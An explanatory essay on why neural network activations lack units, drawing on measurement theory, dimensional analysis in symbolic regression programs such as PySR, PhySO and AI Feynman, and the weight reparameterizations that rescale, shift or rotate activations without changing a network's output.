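# Missing units and basis freedom in neural activations

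## What is a unit, and what kind of number is an activation?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers study activations to find out what a trained network computes, and some look for short formulas that relate a few quantities, as in physics. But activations have no units, unlike the quantities in physical formulas, which are measured in units such as metres and seconds. An engineer can often stretch, shift or rotate activations without changing the network's outputs, by making a matching change elsewhere in the network. There is often a similar freedom in choosing the basis, which is the set of axes used to give an activation vector its coordinates.

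### Quantities, dimensions and units

A cyclist riding at 10 metres per second is travelling at the same speed as one riding at 36 kilometres per hour. *Quantities and units*, a vocabulary of measurement from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude can be expressed as a number and a reference. The reference is usually a unit, an amount of the same kind of quantity that people have agreed to compare against. NIST, the US standards agency, writes the value of a quantity A as a product, A = {A}[A], where [A] is the unit and {A} is the number. The cyclist's speed is then 10 × (1 m/s) = 36 × (1 km/h). The number is 3.6 times larger in km/h because 1 km/h is 1/3.6 m/s.

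The dimension of a quantity is the kind of thing it measures, written as a product of powers of base quantities such as length (L), mass (M) and time (T). Speed has dimension LT⁻¹ in any unit, and force has LMT⁻². Physicists use dimensions to reject formulas before looking at any data. For example, a formula that adds a length to a time makes no sense.

When all the exponents are zero, the quantity is dimensionless. An aircraft's Mach number, its speed divided by the speed of sound, is the same whether both speeds are in knots or in metres per second. ISO notes that a dimensionless quantity still conveys more than a number does. For example, a Mach number of 0.8 and a mass fraction of 0.8 are the same number but describe different things. Activations also come without units, but that is not enough to make them dimensionless, because nobody assigned them units that could cancel as they do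 in a Mach number.

Whether a formula holds can also depend on the units. The kinetic energy of a body is ½mv², so a mass of 2 kg moving at 3 m/s has an energy of 9 joules. Entering the same speed as 10.8 km/h gives 116.64, which is not the energy in joules. ISO therefore distinguishes a quantity equation, which holds in any units, from a numerical value equation, which holds only for the specified units. A formula that a computer fits to a column of recorded numbers is always a numerical value equation. In physics, one can derive a quantity equation from it because the units of each column are recorded.

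### What a change of scale leaves intact

Water at 40 °C is not twice as hot as water at 20 °C, because the factor of two depends on where the Celsius scale puts its zero. The same temperatures are 104 and 68 in Fahrenheit, a ratio of about 1.53, and 313.15 and 293.15 in kelvins, which start from absolute zero, a ratio of about 1.07. Ratios between temperature differences stay the same after conversion. The step from 20 to 40 °C is twice the step from 10 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 36 and 18 degrees.

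Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, generalised from such cases by classifying scales according to how their values can be transformed without losing anything the scale could do before. He was responding to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured and had ended in disagreement. Lengths can be multiplied by a positive constant, x′ = ax, as when converting inches to centimetres. They form a ratio scale, so called because this preserves ratios. Celsius temperatures and calendar dates form an interval scale, on which the zero can also be shifted, x′ = ax + b. The hardness ranking of minerals is an ordinal scale, which allows any order-preserving change. Numbers on football shirts are only labels and form a nominal scale, which allows any one-to-one relabelling.

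Counts have the most restrictive type of scale, because counting twelve eggs involves no choice of unit or zero. Stevens at first classified counting as a ratio scale, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, in 1959 he gave scales with a natural unit the separate name "absolute". The only transformation allowed on an absolute scale is the identity, which leaves every value unchanged.

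The more transformations a scale allows, the less information its numbers carry. According to Suppes (2009), in *Measurement Theory and Engineering*, a claim about numerical quantities is empirically meaningful only if no appropriate transformation changes whether it is true. "This road is twice as long as that one" meets this test, since switching between miles and kilometres doesn't affect whether it is true, but "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" does not when the temperatures are in Celsius.

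Statisticians have disagreed about how far to take this. Stevens also listed which statistics suit which scale, and textbooks and software turned the lists into rules. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that the rules do not work in practice. Analysts have often learned something useful from a statistic the rules forbid, and the scale type of real data may not be evident. They retell a story by the statistician Frederic Lord about a professor accused of selling unusually low football numbers to freshmen. The numbers are only labels, but averaging them is a good way to check the accusation. The objection is fair when scale types are used to prohibit statistics. It does not make "twice as hot" meaningful, though, and Stevens's question about what one may change is still worth asking about any unfamiliar number. For activations,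 the answer depends on where in the network they are.

### How a network computes an activation

In a plain network layer, each output number is a weighted sum of the inputs passed through a fixed function. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, write it as

$$a_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j, \qquad y_i = f(a_i + b_i).$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ and the biases $b_i$ are numbers that training adjusts. The weighted sum is a linear map, and $f$ is a nonlinearity, without which a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear map. A common choice for $f$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and 1.5, and a bias of 0.2, the sum is 0.5 + 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.7. The ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the activation is 3.7. The $y_i$ of a layer form its activation vector.

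Current language models are mostly transformers, which arrange such layers around a running total. The model first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows from the standpoint of the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer an attention block brings in information from the current and earlier tokens and adds its result to the stream. Then a feedforward block, or MLP, which is a plain layer with a further linear map behind it, adds its own. If $h^0$ is the starting vector and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the two contributions of layer $l$, the stream after $L$ layers is

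$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^l + m^l\right).$$

A last linear map turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A sum of ever more vectors tends to get longer. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this growth as the reason why transformers need normalization layers, which bring each vector to a standard size. The older design is LayerNorm, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, in the form now usual,

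$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i, \qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_j x_j, \qquad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the coordinates and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Training sets the gains $\gamma_i$ and the biases $\beta_i$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, about 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich introduced, drops the mean and divides by the root mean square:

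$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

The vector (1, 1, 7, 7) has mean 4, standard deviation 3 and root mean square 5. With all gains at 1 and all biases at 0, and ignoring $\epsilon$, LayerNorm turns it into (−1, −1, 1, 1) and RMSNorm turns it into (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4). Multiplying the input by ten changes neither result. Adding 5 to every coordinate doesn't change LayerNorm's result, but it changes RMSNorm's to roughly (0.63, 0.63, 1.26, 1.26). Zhang and Sennrich hypothesized that LayerNorm was useful because of its invariance to rescaling, and that its invariance to shifts was dispensable. In their experiments RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. Llama, Mistral and Qwen, three large families of open models, all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*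 (2026).

In the usual transformer design, described in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), each block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original, which is not rescaled. This normalization therefore doesn't settle the scale of the activations, and anyone who records "the activations at layer 20" has to choose between the normalized copy and the original.

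### Fitting a formula to numbers

Kepler derived his third law, that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's radius, from patterns in thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations. Symbolic regression automates this sort of discovery by searching for a short formula that fits the data, whereas ordinary regression only adjusts the constants in a given formula.

Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes how the open-source program PySR searches for formulas. The program stores each formula as a tree. The tree for 1.8x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, has five nodes: a plus sign at the top, 32 and a multiplication sign below it, and 1.8 and x below the multiplication sign. PySR starts with populations of small random trees. It repeatedly draws a handful, usually picks the fittest,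 copies it and mutates the copy by changing, adding or deleting a node. Sometimes it instead swaps branches between two trees, which is called crossover. It simplifies the algebra only occasionally, because a redundant formula can be a useful intermediate step. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but a single mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y.

The constants need separate treatment because they can take any real value. In *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints*, Bruneton (2025) puts a placeholder A in the tree for each free constant, then finds its value by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. PySR also fits the constants of each formula with a conventional optimizer.

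Longer formulas can nearly always fit more closely, so error alone would favour monsters. By default PySR takes the number of nodes as a formula's complexity and keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity. The best trade-offs among these form the Pareto front. To choose one of them, as Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, explain, the program looks for the place where extra length buys the most accuracy:

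$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log(\text{loss}_j/\text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j-\text{complexity}_{j-1}}.$$

Suppose the error is 0.10 with five nodes, 0.01 with seven and 0.009 with eleven. The seven-node formula scores about 1.15 and the eleven-node formula about 0.03, so the program picks the one with seven.

Choosing between fitted formulas can be delicate. Tan and colleagues had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, add and multiply three-digit numbers and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, then fitted formulas to its answers. The textbook formula was on the Pareto front for all three tasks, but a different formula scored better each time, which they take as a sign of small systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. Constants also count towards a formula's length, so 1.8x + 32 would shrink to x, a single node, if both temperatures were on the same scale.

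The method needs few additions to work on the inside of a network. Tan and colleagues run the network on sample data and record the numbers that enter and leave some component. The incoming activations become the variables, and each coordinate of the output becomes a target with its own formula. A wide layer has far too many variables for the search, so for the MLP blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct they first reduce the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8 using principal component analysis, which picks new axes along the directions in which the data vary most. The variables in the resulting formulas are therefore coordinates along these new axes rather than the coordinates in which the network stores its numbers.

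A good fit shows that the formula predicts the recorded numbers to within the stated error, on data like the sample. For the thermometers, we can also say what x is, what the 1.8 converts, and why the 32 is there. An activation of 3.7 has no unit. In the small ReLU layer above, doubling the weights and the bias changes it to 7.4, and halving the weights that receive it keeps the output the same. This leaves open what a formula containing that 3.7 can mean.

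## How do units rule out wrong equations in physics?

Units let a physicist reject many formulas without any data, because most ways of combining measured quantities add or equate quantities with different units. This helps with symbolic regression, which has to search an enormous number of possible formulas. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) calculates that a formula of 35 symbols, with 15 variables and operations to choose from at each position, could take about 1.5 × 10⁴¹ forms, too many for any computer to test.

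### The rules

A quantity's dimension can be written as a list of exponents. With length first and time second, a length is (1, 0), a time is (0, 1) and a velocity is (1, −1). Multiplying two quantities adds their lists, dividing subtracts them, and raising a quantity to a power multiplies its list by that power. A distance divided by a time is therefore (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), which is a velocity. Two quantities can be added, subtracted or equated only if their lists are the same.

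Functions such as cos, exp and log accept only dimensionless arguments, whose exponents are all zero, and their results are dimensionless too. The reason is easiest to see for exp, which equals an endless sum:

$$e^x = 1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x^3}{6} + \dots$$

If x were a length, the series e^x = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … would add a number to a length, an area and a volume. The cosine has a similar series. The logarithm of a length fails because converting x from metres to centimetres would add log 100 to log x, whereas converting a length should only multiply it. Formulas in physics avoid these problems by including constants that cancel the units. In the formula for a swing that slowly comes to rest, y = e^(−αt) cos(ωt + φ), α and ω are rates per second, so the seconds cancel in αt and ωt.

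### Counting formulas for a velocity

A small example shows how much these rules exclude. Suppose we want to build a formula for a velocity from a velocity v₀, a length x, a time t and the operations + and /. Each formula is a tree of symbols, as in PySR, and v₀ + x/t and x/t + v₀ count as two different trees. Both operations take two inputs, so every tree has an odd number of symbols.

The one-symbol formulas are x, t and v₀, and only v₀ is a velocity. There are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 three-symbol formulas, because there are two operations and three choices for each quantity. Six of the nine sums are invalid because they add different kinds of quantity. The other three are valid, but only v₀ + v₀ is a velocity. All nine quotients are valid, but only x/t is a velocity, so 2 of the 18 formulas have the units of velocity.

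A tree with five symbols has an operation at the top, a three-symbol tree on one side and a single variable on the other. That makes 2 × 2 × 18 × 3 = 216 trees, of which 11 have the units of a velocity:

| Top of the tree | Formulas that pass | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A sum | v₀ + (v₀ + v₀), (v₀ + v₀) + v₀, v₀ + x/t, x/t + v₀ | 4 |
| A quotient with a single variable below the line | (x + x)/t | 1 |
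| A quotient with v₀ above the line | v₀/(v₀/v₀), v₀/(x/x), v₀/(t/t) | 3 |
| A quotient with x above the line | x/(t + t), x/(x/v₀) | 2 |
| A quotient with t above the line | t/(t/v₀) | 1 |

The share of formulas that pass falls from 33 percent to 11 percent to 5 percent as the formulas get longer. Five of the 11 formulas that pass reduce to v₀, and all 11 give only five different functions: v₀, 3v₀, v₀ + x/t, 2x/t and x/(2t).

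Tenachi and colleagues give a similar example that also allows cos. They report that requiring consistent units cuts the number of five-symbol formulas from 268 to 6. Counting every tree gives 327, of which 11 have consistent units. The 111 trees that contain cos all fail, because five symbols are too few to build a dimensionless argument for cos and still produce a velocity. Tenachi and colleagues must leave some trees out, since both their totals are lower, but they do not state their counting rule. Dropping the five formulas that reduce to v₀ would bring the 11 down to their 6.

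### The Buckingham pi theorem

All the formulas that pass have a common form, which follows from the fact that a physical law holds in any units. This includes units chosen for convenience, so let x itself be the unit of length and t the unit of time. If x is 20 metres and t is 4 seconds, the new unit of velocity is 5 metres per second, and a v₀ of 3 metres per second becomes 0.6. In general v₀ becomes v₀t/x, the unknown velocity v becomes vt/x, and x and t both become 1. A law v = f(v₀, x, t) then reads vt/x = f(v₀t/x, 1, 1). Only one number on the right can still vary, so

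$$v = \frac{x}{t}\, g\!\left(\frac{v_0 t}{x}\right)$$

for some function g of one variable. The five functions from the count correspond to g(s) = s, 3s, s + 1, 2 and ½.

By the Buckingham pi theorem, a law relating n quantities that involve k independent dimensions can be rewritten as a relation among n − k dimensionless products, often called pi groups. The velocity law has four quantities (v, v₀, x and t) and two dimensions, which gives two groups, vt/x and v₀t/x.

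In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) use linear algebra to find the dimensionless groups. They write the unit exponents of each variable as a column of a matrix M and look for lists of powers p with Mp = 0, since the product of the variables raised to those powers is dimensionless. For v₀t/x, the powers of v₀, x and t are 1, −1 and 1. The length exponents add up to 1 − 1 = 0 and the time exponents to −1 + 1 = 0.

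*Enhancing Symbolic Regression and Universal Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Dimensional Analysis* (Podina, Darooneh and colleagues, 2024) works through a larger case, the difference in gravitational potential energy U = Gm₁m₂(1/r₂ − 1/r₁). The equation has six quantities and three dimensions (mass, length and time), so three dimensionless groups are enough. With π₁ = Ur₂/(Gm₁²), π₂ = m₂/m₁ and π₃ = r₁/r₂, the law becomes π₁ = π₂(π₃ − 1)/π₃. Other choices of groups would also work, but the same law would look different.

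Sometimes only one group is left, so it must be a constant and there is no formula to search for. For the electric field E at a distance r from a charge q, the only group is Eε₀r²/q, where ε₀ is a constant of nature, and a single clean measurement shows that the group equals 1/(4π). Bruneton finds that units alone settle 26 of 117 equations in the Feynman benchmark, a standard test for symbolic regression that Udrescu and Tegmark compiled mainly from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*.

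### Forbidding symbols while a formula is being built

Tenachi and colleagues built a program, PhySO, that applies the unit rules as it writes each formula. Judging by the velocity count, an ordinary search that discarded formulas with wrong units only at the end would probably waste much of its work. PhySO writes a formula one symbol at a time, with each operation before its inputs, so v₀ + x/t becomes the sequence +, v₀, /, x, t. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, gives every available symbol a probability of coming next. Before PhySO draws a symbol, it works out which units that position requires and sets the probability of every unsuitable symbol to zero.

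In the velocity example with cos, the whole formula must be a velocity. This rules out x, t and cos for the first symbol and leaves v₀, + and /. Suppose PhySO draws +. Both inputs of the sum must then be velocities, and it draws v₀ for the left one and / for the right. The numerator can have any units, because a suitable denominator could still make the quotient a velocity. Once PhySO has drawn x for the numerator, the denominator must be a time. The next symbol can be t or an operator that starts a longer expression with units of time, such as the + in t + t, but it can't be v₀, x or cos.

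This masking of symbols can conflict with the limit on length. PhySO allows at most 34 symbols per formula and favours formulas of about eight. If a half-written formula needs more symbols to get its units right than the limit leaves room for, the program discards it. *Physical Symbolic Optimization* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) reports that this happens to about 90 percent of formulas early in training. To help it learn to avoid such formulas, the network also receives the units of the neighbouring symbols and the units required next. PhySO writes formulas in batches of 10,000, compares them with the data, and adjusts the network to make formulas like the best 5 percent more likely.

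### What the filter is worth in practice

On the Feynman benchmark without noise, PhySO recovered the exact formula in 58.5 percent of runs. DSR, an earlier program that learns in much the same way but ignores units, scored about 42 percent. The comparison is not perfectly even, because DSR could try only half as many formulas and about 5 percent of its score comes from another set of problems. Tenachi and colleagues think neither difference explains the gap.

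The advantage is larger with noisy data. With 10 percent noise, PhySO still recovered more than 53 percent of the formulas. A program called uDSR, which combines five search techniques and beats PhySO on clean data, fell to 10.7 percent, and the second version of AI Feynman fell to 0.7 percent. This makes sense because noise changes the measured values but not their units.

Tenachi and colleagues also switched off parts of PhySO to see which ones mattered. They used six formulas from physics and astronomy, with noiseless simulated data and five runs per formula:

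| Version of PhySO | Average exact recovery |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 100% |
| Mask on, but the network does not see the units | 63% |
| Network sees the units, but no mask | 47% |
| Network without any information about units | 37% |
| Mask on, symbols drawn at random | 37% |
| Symbols drawn at random, no mask | 23% |

The mask and the unit information each help, and they help most in combination. Only the complete program found the formula for the slowing swing. But the test covered only six formulas, and the mask made the search worse for one of them, the density of a dark-matter halo. Random drawing found that formula in every run without the mask and in 20 percent of runs with it. The formula is one over a cubic polynomial, and Tenachi and colleagues explain that the restrictions can slow the search on such an easy problem.

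Units seem to matter less when a program has other ways of simplifying the problem. AI Feynman solved all 100 main equations of the benchmark with its unit module and 93 without it. The program trains a neural network to fit the data and uses it to test for symmetries, such as a result that depends only on x₂ − x₁. Without units, it needed six such steps to find Newton's law of gravitation, and these steps also grouped G, m₁ and m₂ into a single factor. Udrescu and Tegmark conclude that dimensional analysis often saves time but usually isn't needed. However, their data had no noise, and they had tuned the program on the same 100 equations.

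In programs that evolve a population of formulas, such as PySR, the results depend heavily on how the filter is applied. Reissmann, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Genetic Symbolic Regression via Semantic Backpropagation*, discarded every formula with the wrong units, and exact recovery fell by 89 percent. The first generation consists of random formulas, hardly any of which have the right units, so few were left to evolve. Discarding formulas with wrong units can also remove some that are one small change away from the right answer. Adding a penalty for wrong units to the error gave worse fits than ignoring units altogether.

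Repairing the formulas worked better. Their program computes the units of a formula from the variables upwards, compares the result with the units of the target, and then works back down the tree to find the part that causes the mismatch. It replaces that part with an expression from a prepared library. For example, if a formula adds a plain number to a mass, the program can replace the number with another mass. Repair raised average exact recovery from 30.3 to 44.3 percent, which is still below PhySO's rate.

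Bruneton's 2025 program has the highest score, recovering 91.6 percent of the 117 benchmark equations, more than 20 percentage points above any earlier method. It swaps branches between two formulas only where the branches have the same dimension. It also keeps the best formula for each combination of length, number of constants and similar features, so that the population stays varied. Units explain only part of the improvement, since Bruneton reports that keeping the population varied was enough on its own to beat earlier programs.

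### Removing the units first or keeping them

AI Feynman and PhySO use units in opposite ways. AI Feynman first replaces the variables with dimensionless ones. In Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/d², the squared distance d² is the sum of the squared differences between the two bodies' x, y and z coordinates, so the force depends on nine variables (G, the two masses and six coordinates). Their units involve only mass, length and time, so six dimensionless variables are enough. These are m₂/m₁ and the other five coordinates divided by x₁. The program also divides the force by Gm₁²/x₁². It then works only with pure numbers, and any formula it finds will have the right units when converted back to the original variables.

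Tenachi and colleagues object that this conversion discards useful constraints. They give the example m₂/m₁ − x₂/x₁, which subtracts a ratio of lengths from a ratio of masses. After the conversion, both ratios are ordinary variables, so the expression becomes allowed and takes only three symbols. In the original variables, lengths can be added only to lengths and masses only to masses, which steers a search towards sums of squared lengths like d².

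The objection is right about the search but not about which laws are possible. In the original variables, m₂/m₁ − x₂/x₁ is dimensionally valid because both ratios are dimensionless. A program that keeps the units could therefore write it, but would need seven symbols, and more to turn the result into a force. By the pi theorem, both methods allow the same laws. They differ in which laws have short formulas, and a search finds short formulas first.

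Removing the units also gives no protection if the program later puts them back. When AI Feynman fails to solve the dimensionless problem, it returns to the original variables and fits them without regard to units. One of the benchmark problems is the kinetic energy K = ½m(v² + u² + w²), where v, u and w are the components of the velocity. Among the shorter formulas that AI Feynman proposed for it, Tenachi and colleagues found

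$$K = \arcsin\!\left(0.169\, e^{-3.142m + w}\right).$$

PhySO's mask would exclude this equation because it adds a mass to a velocity, puts the sum into an exponential, and equates an energy with an angle.

Good evidence supports removing units when data are scarce. Podina and colleagues gave PySR ten noiseless data points for each of seven textbook laws. In the original variables, it recovered only the law for gravitational force. After conversion to dimensionless variables, it recovered six, but that count includes Coulomb's law for the force between two charges, for which they ran no search. The conversion had also reduced the gravitational law to π₁ = −π₂. In the original variables, PySR's formula for the terminal velocity of a falling object added an area to a mass and took the sine of an area. It fitted the ten points moderately well, with a mean squared error of 0.47, but the error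 on new points was 424.5. With 100 points per law, PySR recovered all the dimensionless versions but still failed on most of the originals.

They also looked for a missing term, AN²/(B² + N²), in an equation for the growth of a cell population. N is the number of cells, and A and B are constants that differ between populations. They treated the number of cells as a dimension of its own, which is legitimate because one could count cells in thousands instead of one by one. Dividing N by B and the whole term by A leaves α²/(1 + α²), with α = N/B as the only variable. PySR found this version exactly but did not find the original, even with data from 50 simulated populations instead of ten.

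Bruneton combines the two approaches. His program keeps the units of every variable but adds dimensionless ratios and sums of squared differences to the list of available symbols. For Newton's law of gravitation, this adds 50 variables to the original nine, which makes the search space much larger. But one of the new variables, n, is the squared distance between the masses, so the law shortens to Gm₁m₂/n. The program's first random batch of formulas often included this one. Choosing the new variables relied on knowledge of physics, such as the importance of distances in space, so they would help less in a field where nobody knows which combinations to add.

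### What units leave open

Units can't determine pure numbers, such as the ½ in ½mv², because mv² also has units of energy. When Tenachi and colleagues gave PhySO data on the total energy of fast-moving particles, it found Einstein's formula E = mc²/√(1 − v²/c²) every time. Among the simpler approximations, it also found ½mv², the classical kinetic energy, but ranked it below mv². The data included each particle's rest energy, which is larger than either expression, so mv² was both shorter and closer to the data.

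Some pure numbers depend on how people define their constants. One formula that AI Feynman failed to find, from an electrodynamics textbook, contained a factor of 4π that took seven symbols to write. Udrescu and Tegmark point out that the factor would have disappeared if they had used Coulomb's constant k instead of 1/(4πε).

Different kinds of quantity can also have the same dimension. Energy and torque (the turning effect of a force) both have dimensions of mass times length squared over time squared, so a formula that adds one to the other passes the dimensional test. The test also excludes nothing when all the variables are dimensionless, as in the law of refraction, which relates two angles and a refractive index.

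The largest gap is in the pi theorem itself, which reduced the velocity law to v = (x/t) g(v₀t/x), where g can be any function. Even v = (x/t) cos(v₀t/x) has the right units. We have to choose g using data, and the data may not be good enough.

Tenachi and colleagues faced this problem with measurements of exploding stars, which astronomers use to trace the expansion of the universe. They wanted a formula for the square of the expansion rate H as a function of x = 1 + z, where the redshift z is a pure number that measures how much light has been stretched on its way to us. Because x has no units, any function of x passes the unit test once it is multiplied by a squared rate. The standard cosmological model gives H² = H₀²(Ωx³ + 1 − Ω), where Ω is matter's share of the universe's energy. This formula has 14 symbols and had an R² of 0.917, where 1 is a perfect fit. PhySO found a nine-symbol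 formula, a constant times √(θ + x), with an R² of 0.995. Tenachi and colleagues do not take this as evidence against the standard model, because nearby stars dominate the data and the analysis left out other observations, such as the cosmic microwave background.

Podina and colleagues had a similar result with a predator-prey model. Removing the units turned the missing term into −xy/(1 + x), which has two variables and no unknown constants. This was the greatest simplification in any of their examples, but PySR still didn't find the term. A multiple of xy fitted almost as well, and both expressions were dimensionless, so units couldn't rule out the wrong one.

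### Constants that carry units

The most important weakness of the filter is that a constant can have units too. The sum x + t is illegal, but x + ct is fine if c is a velocity. In the same way, cos(x) becomes legal as cos(kx) if k is a number per metre. Almost any formula can be rescued like this. AI Feynman's formula for kinetic energy becomes

$$K = K_0 \arcsin\!\left(0.169\, e^{-m/m_0 + w/w_0}\right),$$

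where K₀ is 1 joule, m₀ is about 0.318 kilograms and w₀ is 1 metre per second. It gives the same numbers as before and now obeys every rule. In ISO's terms, the constants have turned a numerical value equation into a quantity equation. Given one free constant for each variable and one for the result, the same can be done to any formula: divide each variable by its constant, and multiply the result by the last one.

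Physicists can't ban constants with units, because many true laws need them. In Newton's law of gravitation, the product of two masses divided by a squared distance has the units of force only after it is multiplied by G. A search for new laws therefore has to allow constants that nobody has identified yet. PhySO normally requires the user to state the units of each constant. If the user doesn't know them, Tenachi and colleagues suggest adding a constant for each variable, with the same units as that variable, plus one with the units of the result, and letting the program combine them.

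Tenachi and colleagues tested this on five known laws. From data on the pressure P, amount n, temperature T and volume V of a gas, PhySO found P = CnT/V. It built C by multiplying a constant pressure by a constant volume and dividing by a constant amount and a constant temperature, which gives C the units of the ideal gas constant. It found the need for a gravitational constant in the same way. It used no such constant for the energy of two interfering waves, where the true law needs none. Building constants this way made the formulas longer, so they had to raise the preferred length from 8 to 12 symbols. They note that a search is usually harder when the units of the constants are unknown.

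Adding constants with units can repair a wrong formula, but it also makes the formula longer. The repaired arcsine formula needs three such constants, whereas ½m(v² + u² + w²) needs none, so a search that favours short formulas will rank the correct one higher if both fit. Units can therefore still serve as a weaker filter, by penalising formulas that mix quantities of different kinds. Even this requires a known unit for every variable, which Tenachi and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method. Activations have no known units, so the filter can't be applied to them.

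Physicists can also check a constant with units outside the fit, because it usually describes something they can measure in another way. The value of G that fits the orbits of planets must agree with the value measured using two lead balls in a laboratory. To defend the arcsine formula, someone would have to explain why a mass of 0.318 kilograms should affect the kinetic energy of every moving object, and find the same mass in other experiments.

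## Which changes to the activations leave the network's output the same?

Converting every length from metres to centimetres multiplies the numbers by 100, and the laws of physics still hold. The nearest equivalent in a neural network is a reparameterization, a change of weights that alters some activations but gives the same output for every input. The allowed transformations at a given place in the network are the changes to its activations that a reparameterization can produce. Only a few places allow rescaling, shifting and rotation together. For example, the activations of ReLU units can be rescaled but not rotated. In most current language models, the residual stream can be rotated, but its coordinates cannot be rescaled separately.

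### Undoing a change in the next layer

The freedom is greatest where one linear map directly follows another. Suppose the first map produces an activation vector h and the second computes Wh + c. Take any invertible matrix A (one that another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo) and any vector b, and replace h with h′ = Ah + b. An engineer can do this by multiplying the weights and bias of the first map by A and then adding b to the bias. Because h = A⁻¹(h′ − b),

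$$Wh + c = WA^{-1}h' + \left(c - WA^{-1}b\right).$$

The second map therefore gives the same result as before if its weights become WA⁻¹ and its bias becomes c − WA⁻¹b.

For a numerical example, let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If h = (3, 1) and the second map has weights (2, 5) and a bias of 0.5, its output is 6 + 5 + 0.5 = 11.5. After the change, the activations are (8, 2), the weights are (−3, 8) and the bias is 19.5, so the output is still −24 + 16 + 19.5 = 11.5. For an input with h = (1, 2), the activations become (5, 1), and both networks output 12.5. But from the first input to this one, the second activation rises from 1 to 2 in the original network and falls from 2 to 1 in the new one.

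A purely linear bottleneck allows any invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift). For example, the fine-tuning method LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and C, to a large weight matrix. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that replacing B with BG and C with G⁻¹C leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix G. LoRA has no biases, so its bottleneck doesn't allow a shift.

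### Units with a nonlinearity

Most layers apply a nonlinearity f to their weighted sums z, so a change to the incoming weights affects the activations only through f. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, look for invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies f(Az) = B f(z) for every z. Multiplying the incoming weights by A then multiplies the activations by B, and the next layer can undo this with B⁻¹.

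The units in a layer have no inherent order, so when f acts on each unit separately, reordering them always leaves the network's output the same, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights.

The ReLU also allows rescaling, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for every positive α, and each unit can have its own α. This is why doubling some weights could turn an activation of 3.7 into 7.4 without affecting the output. A negative α fails because the ReLU would then keep the values it used to discard. Rotation fails because it can erase differences between activations. For example, a quarter turn sends the weighted sums (0, 1) and (0, 2), which the ReLU would have left unchanged, to (−1, 0) and (−2, 0). The ReLU turns both into (0, 0), and no later layer can recover the difference. Shifts fail because the layer has no bias after the ReLU, and a bias before it doesn't shift every activation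 by the same amount. Adding 3 to weighted sums of −1 and −2, for example, turns two equal activations of 0 into 2 and 1.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers with about 87 percent accuracy. They multiplied the weights of one layer by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The networks lost significantly less accuracy when the matrix only reordered and rescaled the units than when it rotated them. Godfrey and colleagues also proved that the ReLU's allowed transformations are exactly those that send each positive half-axis to a positive half-axis, so the axes of a ReLU layer are fixed except for their order and scale.

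The tanh function squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, so its units can't be rescaled. For example, doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output only from 0.76 to 0.96. But each unit can change sign, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) lists reorderings of units combined with sign changes for tanh, and reorderings combined with positive scaling factors for the ReLU.

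For units that use the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), Godfrey and colleagues list reordering the units as the only change that leaves the output the same, but they consider only matrices, without shifts. If the next layer has a bias, each logistic unit can also change from h to 1 − h, because reversing the sign of z has this effect.

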